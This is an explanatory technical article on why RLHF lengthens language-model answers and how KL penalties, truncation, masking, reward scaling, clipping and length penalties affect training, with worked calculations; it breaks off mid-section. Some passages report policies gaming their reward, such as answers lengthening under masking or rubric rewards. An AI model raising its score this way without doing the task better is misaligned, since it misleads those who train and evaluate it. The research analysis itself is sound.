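# Limiting answer length in reinforcement learning from human feedback: length penalties, KL regularisation and their cost to training

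## How RLHF works and why answers grow longer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers helpfully. Models tend to write longer answers after this training, partly because the score that training maximises, called the reward, rises with length. To limit this growth, engineers penalise length directly, discard or cut long outputs, rescale the reward, or add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. These methods shorten answers, but they often lower the reward that training reaches or the judged quality of the answers, and some runs stop improving.

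### From preference labels to a reward

RLHF begins with a model already trained to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers first fine-tune it on curated example answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces a model that can follow instructions. Reinforcement learning starts from this SFT model.

The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. The label may come from a human annotator, another model or a stand-in such as votes on a website. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that comparisons are used because a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often still choose confidently between two answers.

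From these pairs developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number R(x, y). The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / (exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))).

The formula's probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, while the higher-scoring answer gets 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data. Because the labels don't record the reasons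 for those choices, any feature that helps to predict them can become part of the reward, whether or not the raters cared about it.

### PPO and GRPO

The last stage changes the language model itself, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The classical algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

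Each round of PPO has four steps. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A value network then estimates the expected reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the difference between the actual outcome and that estimate gives the advantage. Finally, the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Estimating the advantage is the difficult step, because the reward model usually gives its score only at the last token, and the value network has to spread that one score back over the whole answer.

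PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

commonly with ε = 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, the objective stops growing once that probability passes 0.12. For a negative advantage the corresponding limit is 0.08. Without some such limit, repeated updates on the same samples can wreck a policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

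Most length experiments of 2025 and 2026 use a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops PPO's value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and receive advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps the clipped update but moves the KL penalty, which classical RLHF subtracts from the reward, into the training loss. Because advantages depend on how answers to the same prompt compare, training reinforces length directly if the longest answers in a group tend to score highest.

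### The KL penalty and its optimum

A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which it learned, and a policy that maximised its score without restraint could settle on odd answers that the model overrates. RLHF therefore maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is a reference model, usually the SFT model, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

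Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the SFT model gives the short one with probability 0.8 and the long one with probability 0.2. A policy with the same probabilities has a KL divergence of zero from the SFT model. If the policy moves to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If it goes on to give the long answer with probability 0.8, the divergence is about 0.83, so the second increase of 0.3 adds much more divergence than the first.

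The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, setting the derivative to zero under the condition that probabilities sum to one makes ln(π/π_ref) equal to the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Hence, as Zhao proves, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). In the example, let the long answer score one point more than the short one. With β = 2 the best policy writes it 29% of the time instead of 20%. With β = 1 the figure is 40%, with β = 0.5 it is 65%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%.

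In practice, β can be very small. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 0.04 in *A Long Way to Go*. With that value, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e²⁵, about 72 billion, at the optimum, so the KL penalty holds back only answers that the SFT model would almost never write. PPO only approximates this optimum, and a run of 150 to 200 steps, like theirs, may not come close to it.

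The formula has no term for length. A higher β makes answers shorter only because the SFT model's answers are short, and it affects a long answer the same way as any other answer with the same reward and the same probability under the SFT model.

### Why the reward rises with length

If the objective has no term for length, the reward is the first place to look for why answers grow longer. Singhal and colleagues examined three sets of preference data on helpfulness, whose labels came from very different sources. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between answers to open-ended questions that call for long responses. Stack takes technical questions from StackExchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD consists of dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers but was prompted to make one of them worse, for instance by an added instruction to be unhelpful.

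| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Mean answer length (tokens) | Label goes to the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The fifth column shows how often a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the labels favour length only mildly. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on that dataset, and averaged the correlations between length and reward. Each correlation is calculated within a single prompt, so it cannot arise from some questions needing longer answers than others. The correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT means that length accounts for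 roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same question.

The two columns measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A scorer that returned only the token count would correlate perfectly with length but match the WebGPT labels only 55.7% of the time. The actual WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of them. A slight preference for longer answers in the data can therefore become a strong one in the reward model's scores when the model learns little else that predicts the labels. PPO then optimises the policy for those scores, and the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

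Whether a reward model favours longer answers depends on what the labels record. A short refusal is usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3. PPO against that reward did not lengthen answers.

Newer reward models do not favour length on every task. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An older DeBERTa-based model picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise, and one of them picked it 81.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% when it was verbose. However, maths problems have right answers that a reward model can learn to recognise, and engineers are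 most concerned about answers growing longer on open-ended requests.

### Growth in current models

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes a recent production case. The reward model used in training was a large language model that reasoned about two answers at a time, then graded each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The policy generated 16 answers to every prompt. When this reward was used alone, responses rapidly grew longer.

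Most of the added text was in the reasoning trace, which the model writes before its final answer. The reward model never received this trace, so NVIDIA distinguishes the growth from reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Longer reasoning can earn a higher reward by leading to a better answer. But chat prompts seldom need extensive reasoning, and the company added a length control to cut what it regarded as redundant thinking. The later *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), on a small conversational model, reports considerable growth in both the reasoning and the final answers. That run combined a learned reward with verifiable rewards, which are computed by checks such as whether an output has the required format.

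The amount of growth varies widely between set-ups. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO and a learned reward doubled its average answer length on a benchmark of hard chat prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with a related algorithm and a reward for quality only. Its average output, including reasoning, grew by 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens.

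The training algorithm can cause part of the growth. GRPO in its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a failed answer with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that long failures are therefore corrected less strongly than short ones, which nudges the policy towards longer answers when it is wrong. The analysis concerns verifiable rewards, but the averaging works the same way with a reward model. Longer answers under GRPO are therefore weaker evidence of a biased reward than longer answers under PPO when PPO weights every token equally.

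### Information or padding

Extra length improves some answers but not others. Singhal and colleagues print two WebGPT questions with answers from before and after PPO. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and discussed the other options, though with some imprecise physics. When asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The answer after PPO added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that it is mostly a matter of "choice and comfort", which explains less than the SFT model's sentence.

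Longer answers also make more claims that could be false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model rewarded using a checklist of desirable features. Its responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, and also made more claims. The evidence is correlational, but it shows how a response can become more complete and less accurate at the same time.

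Other results suggest that the growth is not just padding. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using PPO without a KL penalty. When they used a reward model, answers grew longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. Even after a statistical correction for length and formatting, the model trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 62.8 for one trained on mathematics with a correctness check. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the average score over three benchmarks rose from 20.5 to 32.0 while output grew by 11%, although the score for following precise instructions fell.

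The records of a training run often don't show how much of the added length is useful. In the professional question-answering runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), mean length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token cap, and the paper leaves open how much of the increase was useful elaboration. Limiting length is contested because of this uncertainty. Weng and colleagues warn that indiscriminate penalties may suppress useful content along with the rest. A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward for the explanation in the magnet answer as much as for the repetition in the answer about beds.

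## What each intervention does to the training signal

The measures against length act at different points in a round of training. A cap acts while the policy generates an answer. Omission and masking determine which answers count in the update. Scaling, clipping and length penalties change the reward model's score before it becomes an advantage, and the KL penalty adds a penalty at every token. None of them alters the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried a higher KL coefficient, omission, reward scaling and a length penalty with PPO. Their WebGPT answers averaged 100 tokens before PPO and 230 after, which are convenient lengths for comparing the measures.

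### A higher KL coefficient

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the KL penalty splits into a sum with one term per token:

ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ ln(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)).

PPO implementations use this sum directly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives every token a reward of −β times its own log-ratio and adds the reward model's score at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which the final token of a summary has a score of 4.50 and all the other rewards are KL penalties.

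Suppose the policy has drifted from the SFT model by 0.1 nats (natural-log units) at every token, which means it gives each token about 10% more probability than the SFT model does. At β = 0.04, the KL penalty is 0.04 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.4 for a 100-token answer and 0.92 for a 230-token answer, so the longer answer has to score 0.52 points higher to offset its larger penalty. Singhal and colleagues raised β to 0.12, which would raise the penalties to 1.2 and 2.76 and the gap to 1.56. Ordinary PPO raised the average WebGPT reward by only 0.70, so on this assumption the gain offsets the extra penalty at the lower coefficient but not at the higher one.

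*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) states that the summed penalty is the length times the average penalty per token, so a fixed β acts like β times the length. Averaging over tokens removes this effect. GRPO in its original form averages its whole loss this way, including the KL term, so both example answers would receive a penalty of 0.004. Raising β in GRPO therefore gives much less direct control over length than raising it in PPO.

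The reference model in a KL penalty also affects answer length. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of −α ln π(y|x), which rewards the policy for writing improbable text. Each additional token makes the whole answer less probable, so the policy can increase the bonus just by continuing. If each token has probability 0.5, the bonus is 69α for 100 tokens and 159α for 230. Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by length to prevent this. A KL penalty has less of this problem because it compares two models that both give long answers low probabilities.

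### When drift is uneven

Measurements contradict the assumption of equal drift. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method without a separate reward model, with its reference model, and found that the divergence was high in the first tokens and fell as the answer went on. Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuned summarisers with the pre-trained model. Most tokens were ones the pre-trained model would also have chosen, and the changes were mainly at the beginning and the end. In *Less is More* (2026), where a small model learned from a larger one, the 100 tokens with the highest KL divergence accounted for about 93% of the loss over the whole output. None of these studies used PPO with a helpfulness reward, but all three found the change concentrated in part of the output. If the whole 10 nats of drift fell within the first 100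 tokens, the penalty for the 230-token answer would also be 0.4, and the last 130 tokens would add nothing to it.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates writing text, which takes hundreds of tokens per attempt at a problem, from making a decision, which counts as a single step. A token-level KL penalty applies to changes in the text in proportion to its length, but to a change in the decision only once. Choosing whether to stop or continue an answer is such a decision. Suppose the SFT model stops after token 100 with probability 0.8 and the trained policy with probability 0.05. Continuing then has a log-ratio of ln(0.95/0.2), or 1.56, which gives a penalty of 0.06 at β = 0.04. If the policy continues as the SFT model would have if it had not stopped, the remaining tokens add no penalty, except for a similar one at each later point where the SFT model would probably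 have ended. A policy's answers can therefore become much longer for a penalty far below 0.52 points.

Short text can also drift far from the reference model. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. At their β of 0.05, the KL penalties are about 2.5 and 4.25 points, well above the 0.92 points in the 230-token example.

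At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the KL penalty on an answer depends on its reward, not its length. Two answers to the same prompt with the same reward have the same total drift from the reference model, so the longer one has less drift per token. The KL penalty penalises length only while training has shifted the policy's style throughout the text, so that each additional token adds some drift.

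### Omitting or cutting long outputs

Singhal and colleagues omitted long answers by replacing each one above a threshold with a randomly chosen answer from the same batch. On WebGPT the threshold was 124 tokens, 24 above the SFT model's average. PPO then doesn't directly change the probability of the long answers, and the policy gets no signal that they were too long. Below the threshold the reward still rises with length, so the update favours an answer of 120 tokens over one of 80 and pushes the policy towards the threshold. If half of the 64 answers in a batch are too long, the update uses at most 32 different answers and counts some of them more than once. The omitted half will tend to include the highest-scoring answers.

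The effect of truncation on training depends on the score that a cut answer receives. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, answers could have at most 156 tokens in training and 256 in evaluation. After ordinary PPO, evaluation answers averaged 230 tokens, longer than any answer the policy had completed in training, so the cap alone did not teach it to finish within 156 tokens.

Reward models also score unfinished text unreliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that regular truncation gives the reward model text unlike its training data and makes its scores unpredictable. Huang and colleagues explain that their reward model learned to produce a score only at the token that marks the end of an answer, so the score is undefined without that token. They assign −1 to any unfinished answer, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses a large negative number such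 as −10. A fixed score discourages overrunning only if finished answers usually score higher. Huang and colleagues print one finished summary, from the SFT model, that scored −3.4, which is lower than the −1 an unfinished summary would have received.

With verifiable rewards the usual score for a cut answer is zero, or whatever a wrong answer gets. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, shows what training then maximises. For each prompt, the expected reward is

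P(answer finishes within the limit) × accuracy of the finished answers.

Expected reward here is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers, and training can raise either factor. If 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct, the expected reward is 0.30. If 90% finish and 45% of those are correct, it is 0.405, although the finished answers are less accurate. Something similar happened when Skywork trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit, which initially cut off about 40% of answers. In the first 100 steps, the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply, while overall accuracy rose because far fewer answers exceeded the limit.

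The policy learns to shorten its answers before it learns to make them correct. It also can't learn which long answers would have been correct, because they score the same as wrong ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as over-penalising long but correct exploration. The problem affects some tasks more than others. With the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 75% of answers to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500.

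### Masking the advantage

Masking lets the policy write up to the limit but sets the advantage of every answer cut off there to zero. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a widely used variant of GRPO, does this because punishing sound reasoning for its length adds noise to the reward. The Skywork report tested two versions. One excludes cut answers from the group's mean and standard deviation, and the other includes them with a reward of zero and masks them afterwards. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with two correct answers, one wrong answer and three cut off has a mean reward of 2/3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second, so the second version gives the correct answers a larger positive advantage and the wrong answer a smaller negative one.

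| Answer | No mask | Masked before computing the mean | Masked after computing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct (two answers) | +1.41 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Finished, wrong (one answer) | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Cut off (three answers) | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the advantages add up to +2.1 for the finished answers and −2.1 for the cut answers, so the update favours finishing. Masking the cut answers before computing the mean makes the finished answers' advantages add up to zero. The policy still learns which finished answers are better, but gets no overall push towards finishing. This version is the GRPO form of omission. Masking the cut answers after computing the mean leaves the finished answers' total at +2.1, so some of the push remains, but the update no longer directly makes the cut answers less likely.

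The Skywork runs followed this order. Masking before the mean raised the accuracy of finished answers, but the share of answers cut off at the limit grew steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report describes this as a form of reward hacking. Masking after the mean gave results in between. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, likewise found that masking makes answers lengthen faster, and that masking 30% of the eligible answers has about the same effect as masking them all.

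### Reward scaling

Reward scaling replaces each reward R with

R′ = (R − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are moving averages of the mean and standard deviation over recent batches. The formula subtracts a number and divides by another, and the two operations have different effects.

Subtracting a constant μ from the reward R leaves the best policy unchanged. The subtraction multiplies the exp(R/β) term in the formula for the best policy by exp(−μ/β). This factor is the same for every answer, so normalising the probabilities removes it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this holds for any shift that depends only on the prompt.

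Dividing does change the best policy. If c multiplies the reward, the objective becomes

E[cR] − β · KL = c · (E[R] − (β/c) · KL).

The factor in front of the bracket does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying the reward by c at a fixed β is therefore the same as dividing β by c. Scaling multiplies the reward by 1/σ, so the effective KL coefficient is βσ. This strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward when σ is above 1 and weakens it when σ is below 1. With β = 0.04, for example, a standard deviation of 2 gives an effective coefficient of 0.08, and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.02.

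The difference can be noticeable within a single project. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes by the same recipe, and the standard deviations of their scores were 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. If each model's scores were divided by their standard deviation, a β of 0.05 would have the same effect as a β of 0.083, 0.068 or 0.096 on the unscaled scores. For the same reason, coefficients from different papers are hard to compare unless the spread of the rewards is known. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) searched over values from 0.0001 to 0.5.

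Adjusting the learning rate cannot undo the change, because it scales the reward and KL terms equally. Kim and Barke (2026) make this point in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies training on answers written with the help of hints. Such training can amplify the reward in the same way. They simulated a task small enough for exact gradients and multiplied the reward by factors from 1/16 to 64. Factors below 1 made training level off at a much lower reward. Factors above 1 led to a higher raw reward, but the original objective, with its full KL penalty, began to fall after about 70 steps.

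The equivalence is exact only while σ stays fixed. Singhal and colleagues report that σ remained fairly constant in their runs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the strength of its KL term relative to the reward varies from prompt to prompt. When all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same, the division magnifies small differences in reward but doesn't change the KL term.

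The order of operations also matters. The optional "reward whitening" that Huang and colleagues describe works on the rewards of individual tokens after the KL charges have gone in, so it divides the score and the charges by the same number and does not change their balance. However, the function subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s and then adds the mean back. A token reward v becomes

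v/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The second term adds the same constant to every token's reward. If every answer in a batch has 50 tokens and a final score of 4.5, and we ignore the KL charges, then m is 0.09, s is about 0.63, and the constant is about −0.05. The constant therefore acts as a length penalty, subtracting about 0.05 points per token, compared with a final reward of about 7.1. Huang and colleagues found that whitening produced shorter summaries, as we would expect from this calculation.

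### Reward clipping

Clipping caps the reward at a fixed value c in both directions and leaves the KL penalty as it was:

R′ = clip(R, −c, c) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested PPO with reward caps of 2 and 4 and with no cap. They clip rewards because a very high score may come from exploiting the reward model, and ignoring the excess removes the incentive to do so. But clipping also ignores the excess when an excellent answer has earned it. With a cap of 2, answers that score 2.5 and 6 both count as 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, that 3.5-point gap means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer 97% of the time. After clipping, only the KL penalty separates the two answers, and it favours the one whose probability the policy has increased less.

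Clipping can reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier example of a GRPO group with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a cap of 2 changes the rewards to 1, 2, 2 and 2. The advantages change from about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6 to about −1.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The answer that originally had a reward of 2 now has the same advantage as the best answer, so training makes it more likely instead of less likely.

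Unlike scaling, clipping depends on the reward model's zero point, which the preference data do not determine. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the average reward from 4.4 to 5.5 on RLCD and from −0.45 to 0.25 on WebGPT. With a cap of 4, an average RLCD answer would have received the same reward before and after PPO, while probably few WebGPT answers would have been affected. Shifting the rewards first so that reference answers average zero reduces this problem, but the cap still needs tuning. Chen and colleagues found that a cap of 1 could hinder learning with ReMax, an algorithm without a value network.

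### Length penalties

The most direct measure is to subtract something for length. Singhal and colleagues used

R′ = R + (1 − length/N) · σ,

where σ is again a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. They describe N as a maximum that answers should not exceed, but set it to about the SFT model's average length: 50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack. With N = 100 and σ = 1, an answer of 100 tokens keeps its reward and an answer of 230 tokens loses 1.3 points. An answer of 50 tokens gains half a point.

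Chen and colleagues used the simpler

R′ = R − α · length,

with α between 0.00005 and 0.001 for PPO. At α = 0.001 the two answers lose 0.10 and 0.23 points.

The formulas are more similar than they look. As long as σ is constant, the "1" in the first formula adds the same amount to every answer, which does not change the best policy. The rest of that formula is a penalty of σ/N per token, so N sets only the steepness of the penalty and is not a target or maximum length. At equal σ, the penalty per token is four times as large on RLCD as on Stack. The comparison between two answers therefore depends on the difference between their penalties. Other papers use the same linear form with different constants. For example, *AutoRule* (2025) subtracts half of (length/300 − 1).

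| Penalty | Charge at 100 tokens | Charge at 230 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, N = 100, σ = 1 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Same formula, N = 250 (*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, dialogue), σ = 1 | −0.60 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Chen and colleagues, α = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Chen and colleagues, α = 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| *AutoRule* | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
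| Lamparth and colleagues, 4 points per 100 tokens | 4.0 | 9.2 | 5.2 |

A negative charge is a bonus. The reward models differ in scale, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the charges range from 0.007 to 5.2 points, so the term "length penalty" gives little idea of size. With σ = 1 and N = 100, the longer answer must score 1.3 points higher before the penalty to match the shorter one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would prefer an answer with that lead 79% of the time. A longer answer that raters would prefer only 75% of the time therefore still ranks below the shorter one. At α = 0.001, the threshold is 53%. The penalty with σ = 1 and N = 100 is also similar in size to the KL charge of 1.56 points that β = 0.12 would put on the same 130 tokens at equal drift.

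Chen and colleagues chose a constant penalty per token, α, because the standard deviation of the reward, σ, is not enough to calculate the right penalty. Removing the linear correlation between reward and length requires a penalty per token equal to their covariance divided by the variance of length. This is ρσ/σ_L, where ρ is the correlation and σ_L is the standard deviation of length. Singhal and colleagues' penalty of σ/N matches it only when σ_L = ρN, which is 72 tokens for the WebGPT correlation of 0.72 and N = 100. If lengths vary more than this, the penalty removes more than the reward model's linear preference for length, and if they vary less, it removes too little. Both ρ and σ_L change as the policy changes, so a constant α will not stay right either, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

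A penalty does not have to start at the first token. *DAPO*'s "soft overlong punishment" applies only near the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

R′ = R − λ · max(0, (length − L_safe)/(L_max − L_safe)).

With a safe length of 150 tokens and a maximum of 250, an answer of 100 tokens receives no penalty and an answer of 230 receives a penalty of 0.8λ. Answers below the safe length are scored on the reward alone, including any preference for length it contains. Other designs compare lengths within a group of answers or multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it.

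### The interventions side by side

| Intervention | What it limits | Setting | Information it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher KL coefficient | Total drift from the SFT model | β of 0.12 instead of 0.04 | Reward differences too small to pay for the drift, whatever the length |
| Omission | Which answers enter the update | Threshold of 124 tokens on WebGPT | All feedback on long answers, including that they are too long |
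| Truncation with a failing score | The chance of overrunning the limit | Score of 0 with a correctness check; −1 or −10 with a reward model | Whether the unfinished answer would have been good |
| Masking the advantage | The direct effect of cut answers on the policy | Advantage of 0, set before or after computing the group's mean | Part or all of the push towards finishing |
| Reward scaling | The size of the reward relative to the KL penalty | Moving mean and standard deviation | The original size of reward differences |
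| Reward clipping | Very high and very low scores | c of 2 or 4 | The ranking of answers beyond the cap |
| Length penalty | Length itself | N of 50 to 200, or α of 0.00005 to 0.001 | Quality differences smaller than the charge for the extra tokens |

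## The view that length carries most of what PPO learns

One explanation for why length limits hurt training is that PPO mostly learns to write more, so a run that cannot lengthen its answers has little left to improve. The evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who started this debate when they released their experiments in October 2023. They revised the work in July 2024 for the Conference on Language Modeling. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, still cites it as the "cleanest precedent" for an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length.

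### The set-up

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. To save memory they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. At their usual KL coefficient of 0.04, 200 steps of PPO took about 16 hours on two GPUs. Extending runs to as many as 400 steps generally did not improve reward or judged quality, so short training alone does not explain the results.

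Singhal and colleagues measured two outcomes. The first is average reward, which cannot be compared across datasets because each dataset has its own reward model. The second is simulated preference, measured as how often one model's answers beat another's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The winners are chosen by AlpacaFarm, which uses 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models such as GPT-4. With 500 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 4 points in either direction, so a win rate of 48% is compatible with no difference.

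By this measure, normal PPO improved on the SFT model, with its answers winning 58% of the time on both WebGPT and Stack and 63% of the time on RLCD.

### Reward gained at equal length

To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, to get the non-length reward gain. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer buckets, where rewards are higher.

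Suppose the SFT model's short answers score 0, its long ones score 1, and 20% of its answers are long, so its average reward is 0.2. After PPO, 80% of answers are long, and each answer scores 0.1 more than an SFT answer of the same length, so the average is 0.9. Of the total gain of 0.7, the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14%.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain, β = 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
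| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Total reward gain, β = 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Non-length gain | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Non-length share | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, PPO at the standard setting raised the reward almost entirely by lengthening answers. Singhal and colleagues note that making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised its reward by more than PPO did at a fixed length.

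The lower half of the table best shows how limiting length affects training. With a stronger KL penalty, the non-length gain stayed near zero on WebGPT and fell on Stack and RLCD. It would have grown if the penalty had led PPO to raise the reward in other ways. Singhal and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted reward against length for their other interventions. On this evidence, limiting length shrinks the whole improvement and does not redirect training towards other qualities.

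The percentages need some caution because the SFT model and the normal PPO model wrote answers of very different lengths on WebGPT and Stack, so few length buckets contain many answers from both. The 2.0% figure therefore rests on a small overlap, which is why Singhal and colleagues added the run with β = 0.12. The total gains also disagree with the average rewards in the paper's table of interventions, which imply gains of 0.70 for WebGPT, 0.69 for Stack and 1.10 for RLCD. With β = 0.12 on Stack, the gain is 0.67 in one table and 0.25 in the other.

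A more basic problem is that the method does not separate padding from useful content that makes an answer longer. The magnet answer described earlier became correct and much longer. If it scores no better than SFT answers of its new length, the method attributes all of its improvement to length. The 98% on WebGPT is therefore an upper limit on the share of the gain that comes from padding, and the true share could be far lower.

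PPO can also learn things other than length, as the results on Stack show. The SFT answers there were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow, and more than half of the reward gain came from within the length buckets. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

### Rewarding length alone

For a more direct test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

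R* = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The target length L was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns a reward of 1. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53. The baseline, which involved no further training, was the longest of eight answers drawn from the SFT model.

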